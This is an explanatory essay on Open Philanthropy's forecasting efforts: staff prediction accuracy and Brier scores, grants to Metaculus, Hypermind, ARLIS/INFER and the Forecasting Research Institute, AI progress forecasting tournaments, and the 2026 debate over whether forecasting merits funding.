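In *Bayesian Mindset* (2021), Karnofsky argued that people can usefully put a probability on almost anything, even without data on how often such things happen. For example, he would not pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030, and he would not sell it for $20. His probability is therefore between 20% and 80%, and 50% is a reasonable start. Stating probabilities separates disagreements about what will happen from disagreements about what matters, and it lets people build a record that others can check. Karnofsky thought the habit had made him slower to dismiss other people's views, and he called calibration training "surprisingly quick and effective".

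Karnofsky acknowledged that some good reasons for a decision are hard to turn into predictions, such as a sense that someone is talented and will do something worthwhile. He also noted that people give unlikely events a 1% or 10% chance because they are wary of going lower. In 2016, he had denied that his AI forecast was a guess of this kind, since he had investigated the question at length and could imagine findings that would have lowered the number. He described the approach as an early-stage idea with a "thin track record".

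In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, Karnofsky (2022) returned to the problem Muehlhauser had been unable to solve. He asked Arb Research to score predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous results.

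| Writer | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens. He thought Heinlein's predictions were poor, but that the three together had done about as well as one might expect from thoughtful people making little effort. Forecasts about transformative AI involved much more work, so he thought they deserved more trust.

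The study still had the problems on Muehlhauser's list. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the writer's average time horizon. The writers had given no probabilities, and there was no baseline for comparison. Karnofsky acknowledged that calling the record "fine" was a judgment call. He and Muehlhauser had already disagreed about how to interpret another result. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, proved accurate. Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts and called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agreed that past forecasters were overconfident, but thought that being right almost half the time about interesting questions still had some value.

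The blogger Dan Luu was much harsher on a different sample, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% accurate and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil claims 86% for himself, and an earlier project that Karnofsky cites found that about half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true. These scores come from different lists and judges, which is a good reason not to rely on any one of them. Scores also depend on how difficult the predictions are. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions. The better forecasters in Luu's sample tended to know their subjects deeply and learn from their errors, though Luu had picked them from memory.

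### The 2022 review of staff forecasts

Open Philanthropy's own record was easier to score. When grant investigators recommended a grant, they could fill in an optional table of predictions, and they usually made between three and eight. Muehlhauser had given four reasons for making such predictions in an internal document that Open Philanthropy later quoted. Checking forecasts might make people more accurate. Numbers are clearer than words, since "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%. A written forecast records what the investigator originally expected of a grantee. And when nobody can measure what a grant achieved, staff can still check whether their predictions about it were right.

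By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Prieto published the results that June.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Came true | 382 |
| Did not come true | 361 |
| Due, but marked "not assessed" | 115 |
| Due, but not yet scored | 487 |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| Other | 57 |

Of the 1,345 predictions that were due, staff had scored 743 as true or false. These had a mean Brier score of 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's first season scored about the same, 0.21, although they answered different questions and could update their forecasts.

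Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides for a workshop, split the score into its parts:

0.217 = 0.004 (calibration error) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (variability)

Variability was almost as high as it can be because about half of the predictions came true. The calibration error of 0.004 is equivalent to a typical gap of about six percentage points between stated probabilities and results, and removing it entirely would improve the score only to 0.213. The weakness was resolution, which was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 69% happen and one in which 31% do. Half of the individual forecasts gave the eventual outcome a probability of at least 60%, but only a quarter gave it 75% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 50%.

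Staff were most overconfident when they were nearly certain. Events to which they gave more than 90% happened only slightly more than half the time. There were eight such predictions, so presumably five came true. This is a tiny sample, but someone who is right 90% of the time would get five or fewer of eight predictions right less than 4% of the time. At the other end, events to which staff gave an average of 6% happened 12% of the time. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that staff had erred towards overconfidence in several ranges of probability. Open Philanthropy replied with a statistical test on the whole calibration curve, which also found overconfidence, though it was mild.

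Muehlhauser thought staff's calibration was better than their resolution because people can become calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge. Resolution requires gathering information about the particular question, and staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. This fits the hypothesis he had passed on in 2016, although grant investigators already knew their fields well. If he was right, they had the knowledge but did not take the time to use it. Another commenter suggested that staff might be choosing the questions they felt least sure about, which would also produce low resolution.

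A second forecaster answering the same questions could have helped distinguish between these explanations. If an outsider who spent an hour on each question did much better, haste would be the likely cause. Tetlock had suggested an outside benchmark in 2016, but according to Prieto's slides, each question still got only one forecast. Outsiders would need confidential information and a lot of background, and they might annoy grantees by pressing them for results.

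The same person usually wrote a prediction and later scored it, since few others knew what had happened. Investigators could therefore choose easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. Some predictions were about their own future decisions, such as an 80% chance of wanting to renew a grant. Most of the predictions overdue for scoring belonged to grants that were still active, so the scored ones may not be typical. Staff framed only 2% of their predictions as bad things that might happen, which was too few to test whether they were too optimistic.

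The review provided little evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Forecasts for later dates were about as accurate as those for earlier ones, but only 13% were for four or more years ahead. Investigators may also have avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard.

Staff also did not seem to be getting more accurate over time, though improving accuracy had been the first of Muehlhauser's four reasons for making forecasts. Prieto was unsure that better scores would justify the extra hours, because calibration is useful in itself and investigators had other work to do. Some of his colleagues did not find the predictions valuable, partly because the predictions had so little to do with decisions. The Brier score also gives the same weight to a forecast about hiring two postdocs as to one about whether the project will succeed. Prieto wondered whether investigators should make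 fewer predictions about individual grants and more about broad questions of strategy.

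## Paying for forecasts and platforms from 2019, and what followed

Open Philanthropy's staff forecasts required little beyond its employees' time. In July 2019, it also began paying outsiders to forecast, first through small contracts and later through grants of several million dollars to build platforms. The table lists all fourteen awards up to December 2022, with amounts published by Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy.

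| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | University of Pennsylvania | Tetlock's forecasting research | $500,000 |
| July 2017 | University of Pennsylvania | Tetlock's system for reasoning in groups (includes $250,000 added in February 2019) | $1,550,000 |
| July 2019 | Metaculus | AI forecasts | $100,000 |
| March 2020 | Good Judgment Inc. | COVID-19 forecasts | $75,500 |
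| August 2020 | University of Pennsylvania | Michael Horowitz's research on forecasting for government | $29,432 |
| February 2021 | University of Pennsylvania | Follow-up to Horowitz's research | $132,181 |
| February 2021 | Hypermind | COVID-19 forecasts | $311,333 |
| March 2021 | Hypermind | AI forecasts | $147,180 |
| March 2021 | Hypermind | AI forecasting tournament with Metaculus | $121,124 |
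| August 2021 | University of California, Berkeley | A course by Jacob Steinhardt | $53,983 |
| September 2021 | ARLIS, University of Maryland | Two forecasting platforms for policymakers | $7,993,780 |
| October 2021 | University of Pennsylvania | Planning a forecasting tournament | $275,000 |
| May 2022 | Metaculus | Platform and services | $5,500,000 |
| December 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | Research and a new platform | $6,305,675 |
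| **Total** | | | **about $23.1 million** |

The first ten awards totaled about $3.0 million over more than five years, while the last four totaled about $20.1 million over sixteen months. ARLIS, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute each received one large award, and those three awards made up 86% of all the money.

The amount of the Hypermind contract is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — COVID-19 Forecasting* (2021) lists $311,333, while Open Philanthropy at one point listed $72,000. Open Philanthropy revised the amount of its Good Judgment Inc. contract three times, so it may have extended the Hypermind contract too. Using the lower figure would reduce the total by only 1%.

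### Forecasts of AI progress

Carl Shulman recommended the 2019 contract with Metaculus. As an external investigator, he could propose awards to organizations he had no ties to without being a full-time employee. Open Philanthropy put his proposals through its usual process.

In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus put a first series of AI questions to AI safety experts and some of its best forecasters. A larger tournament followed, with prize money and 111 questions, some closing within six months and others after more than six years. Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters according to their accuracy, ran the same questions in parallel. Open Philanthropy listed four themes for the tournament: computer hardware, performance on benchmarks, research trends and economic impact.

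By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023) scored Metaculus's combined forecasts on them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters had spread their probability over a range of possible numbers, so he used a log score, which is higher when they put more probability close to the true number. A forecaster who treats every number in the range as equally likely scores 0. Metaculus's forecasts averaged 0.70, and about three in ten scored below 0. The average for all questions of this type on its site was 2.17. The smaller group in the first series had averaged 1.77, though on only 11 such questions. Prieto thought the tournament's questions might have been harder or attracted less effort.

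Prieto also checked whether the forecasters had expected too much progress or too little. There was no sign of overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Metaculus forecasts were too low for AI's scores on benchmarks and too high for growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He was wary of concluding that AI was improving faster than forecasters expected while its effects on the world lagged behind. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

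The forecasts were also overconfident when they were too optimistic. In those cases, the true number fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th and 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers Karnofsky had consulted for his 2016 forecast about AI, organized a narrower exercise on Hypermind in August 2021. Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind for it, probably under the $147,180 contract. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

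The forecasters did badly in the first year, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022). They expected a score of 12.7% on the mathematics test MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. The result on MMLU was also far outside the range they thought likely. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too.

The forecasters then updated their predictions for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the new MATH score, 69.6%, fell within their range, but the MMLU score, 86.4%, was again far outside it. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing methods would probably already give 74.2%, and the forecasters had another month to revise.

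Steinhardt had made his own forecasts by then and compared them with others. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Behind him came the AI experts in Tetlock's existential risk tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, then Hypermind. The ranking depends on two benchmarks, and the tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants partly against Metaculus's newer forecasts for 2024. Someone who had forecast on Hypermind thought its traders were less well informed than others, and recalled that its software had limited how wide a range people could enter, which would have made some of them look more certain than they were.

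The failed forecasts were still useful to at least one participant in Tetlock's tournament, who cited the first-year result as a warning not to underestimate AI.

### Forecasts of COVID-19

In March 2020, Open Philanthropy hired Good Judgment Inc. to publish forecasts about the COVID-19 pandemic. Only superforecasters contributed, and the company combined their forecasts every day and showed the results on a public dashboard. The company also runs Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can forecast, but Open Philanthropy did not pay for the COVID-19 questions there.

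In *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Muehlhauser (2020) hoped the dashboard would save lives by helping health officials and the public plan. He invited medical professionals to suggest questions if they could say exactly how the answers would be determined. Hypermind's contract eleven months later was also to collect and publish forecasts of the pandemic.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a score for either set of forecasts or said who used them. It hired Good Judgment Inc. again in February 2023, paying $150,000 for public forecasts about bird flu, according to Open Philanthropy's *Good Judgment Inc. — H5N1 Forecasts* (2023). That suggests its staff thought the first contract was worthwhile, though it doesn't show why.

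### Forecasts for the US government

Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, used his first grant to study how the US government could make better decisions with quantified forecasts. The result was a white paper, *Keeping Score*, published in February 2021. The second grant paid for follow-up work, according to Good Ventures' *University of Pennsylvania — Geopolitical Forecasting Research (2021)* (2021). The Economist mentioned the white paper in *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), an article about Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament that the British government had opened to its staff in April 2020.

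Open Philanthropy also paid for a second white paper, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). It lists fourteen American forecasting programs since 1994, eleven of which had ended. Many were research projects never meant to be permanent, but the authors thought that programs relying on crowds of forecasters had mostly stalled. Some had advanced the science without a particular user in mind. Officials also found it harder to see the benefit of a forecasting platform than of something like a stealth aircraft. One program ended in 2003, the year it began, because people objected to betting on national security.

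Ciocca and colleagues interviewed officials and analysts about what would make a new platform useful. They recommended putting it in a central office of the intelligence agencies, with classified and unclassified versions. They said it should combine individual forecasts instead of running a market, and give officials context along with each percentage. They also wanted the agencies to write probabilities into their rules for analysts. The interviews showed support for these ideas, but could not show that forecasts would change decisions.

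In September 2021, Open Philanthropy granted almost $8 million over two years to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a government-funded center at the University of Maryland. Open Philanthropy said the money would support two forecasting platforms to help answer policymakers' questions. Muehlhauser was the grant investigator.

One of them, INFER, opened in January 2022. It took over Foretell, a site that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had started in 2020 and that had attracted more than 2,000 forecasters. Adam Russell, the laboratory's chief scientist, led the project. In the announcement, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) wrote that US policymakers would choose the questions and that the answers would directly support their decisions.

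The first questions were to focus on science and technology, including American competitiveness in AI. Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* describes other questions, about the price of aluminum and whether the Serb part of Bosnia would secede. INFER paid its best forecasters a few hundred dollars a month.

What happened to the other platform is less clear. Russell called INFER's public site one of several the program would operate. But when RAND, a policy research organization, took over INFER in February 2024, the team wrote that the program had included a public site "with the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future" (RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024)). A classified site may have opened without a public announcement.

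RAND renamed the platform the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In 2024, people made 32,565 forecasts on it, and a group of 50 selected forecasters consistently beat the rest. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* describes work for researchers studying Russian disinformation in Germany and China's ability to make advanced chips. It also mentions an unnamed government body that wanted forecasts on security crises around the world. These examples describe how users planned to use the forecasts, but none identifies a decision that the forecasts changed.

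The platform had closed by August 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative left a public archive of 298 scored questions and the forecasters' rankings. The archive lists platform totals of 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts.

### The $5.5 million for Metaculus

Metaculus was the only organization to receive both a small contract for forecasts and a large grant for its platform. In May 2022, Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to improve the website and its services. Staff expected the improvements to help them, their grantees and others plan for extreme risks from AI and engineered pathogens. The short public description of the grant included no targets, so there is little to compare the results with. Metaculus announced the award that July (Gaia, 2022, *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*).

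Metaculus has since rewritten its website and made the code open source. The new version was running by January 2025, when a banner on Metaculus' *AI Benchmarks* (2024), a series of questions by Harvard students, announced the change. The 2022 grant probably paid for part of this work, but Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus another $2.75 million for platform development in April 2024.

Metaculus is now also used to test AI forecasters against people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the lead in late 2024 was small enough to be due to chance.

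### A focus area for two years

In February 2024, Tereick announced that Open Philanthropy had made forecasting a focus area. The new program could make larger and more regular grants. According to Good Ventures, the Forecasting Research Institute received $10.1 million in February 2025, more than any of the fourteen earlier grants. A commenter on the EA Forum wrote that the program's 2025 grants totaled $15.9 million, over two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy had spent on forecasting between 2016 and 2022.

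The program, by then called the Forecasting Fund, became inactive on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, said it would still make important forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund. It gave no reason for the closure. Forecasting grants will presumably have to compete with other work on AI, but the change does not show that staff thought the earlier grants had failed.

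### The dispute over whether forecasting deserves funding

Soon afterwards, Marcus Abramovitch published a post that he had kept in draft for three years. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, and had made money on other prediction markets, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting useful. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) argued that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible results. He said they had started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it might solve. He suspected that they kept funding it because it was fun and had become part of their culture.

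Abramovitch accepted that Karnofsky's hits-based giving could justify trying forecasting grants, but he argued that a funder who takes risks also has to stop funding what doesn't work. He compared forecasting with malaria nets, which had saved about 200,000 lives, and with campaigns that had freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages. He knew of no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision.

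His $100 million is a rough figure that covers many organizations, and Open Philanthropy's fourteen awards make up less than a quarter of it. He agreed to correct the post after the Swift Centre, which produces forecasts for clients, denied having received millions. His complaints about gambling on sports and cryptocurrency have little to do with the fourteen awards, since none went to Kalshi or Polymarket, the large betting markets he had in mind.

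Another of his arguments fits the early awards much better. He wrote that if forecasts were so useful, funders would mostly pay people to answer important questions instead of building platforms and tools. Open Philanthropy had started by paying for forecasts, but its five contracts with Metaculus, Good Judgment Inc. and Hypermind came to about $755,000, or 3% of the total. The platform grants to ARLIS and Metaculus came to 58%.

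Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that confidentiality prevented him from giving details. He said its other benefits were too diffuse to measure easily, like those of a think tank or a source of public statistics, and pointed to citations in newspapers and in major reports for policymakers. He also argued that studies recording what different groups expect from AI would help governments decide whom to trust.

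Rosenberg conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". He acknowledged that, besides the poor forecasts of AI progress, researchers still had trouble matching forecasts to the choices officials face. He was uncertain whether the work would prove valuable enough.

Readers cannot check the confidential examples. In a later exchange with critics, Rosenberg said the institute had shared the details with its funders and let them judge. Abramovitch replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. Another critic said that little remained of Rosenberg's case without the parts about AI, and that the institute should therefore compete with other AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg broadly agreed with the comparison. Nearly all his examples date from after December 2022, so they may help to justify Open Philanthropy's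 first, three-year grant to the institute, but they are not evidence about INFER or the earlier contracts.

An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has also funded forecasting, shared some of Abramovitch's skepticism but thought it was too soon to judge. The employee argued that producing forecasts makes an organization ask clear questions, bring disagreements into the open and update its views, and that these habits may be more valuable than the forecasts themselves. Further gains in accuracy would matter little, in the employee's view, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. The argument that it is too soon to judge is stronger for the newer grants than for INFER, which policymakers and researchers had used for several years before it closed.

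Someone from the Swift Centre agreed that forecasting had received too much money, most of it for the wrong things. He thought Metaculus might deserve a few hundred thousand dollars to keep its site running, but that funders had neglected direct work with decision-makers. The Swift Centre sells such work, and he said it was advising a British minister's team. The complaint is not entirely fair to Open Philanthropy, which had tried to reach officials through Horowitz and ARLIS, though even there most of the money went to building platforms. One of the centre's forecasters said he liked Metaculus but that it had "not clearly changed much", and he would have preferred smaller and stranger projects.

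Other commenters gave examples of forecasts that had mattered. One said that research on cultured meat, including some by Open Philanthropy, had redirected millions of dollars to better ways of helping animals, though another doubted that the research had reached the right conclusion. A researcher who collects forecasts of social science experiments said she would no longer run an experiment without using them to decide how many participants she needed. Abramovitch thought that asking three smart people would usually do just as well. The researcher replied that this was a way of forecasting, and that people know from research how well small groups do. In her own data, averaging people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and most of that reduction came from the first five or ten people.
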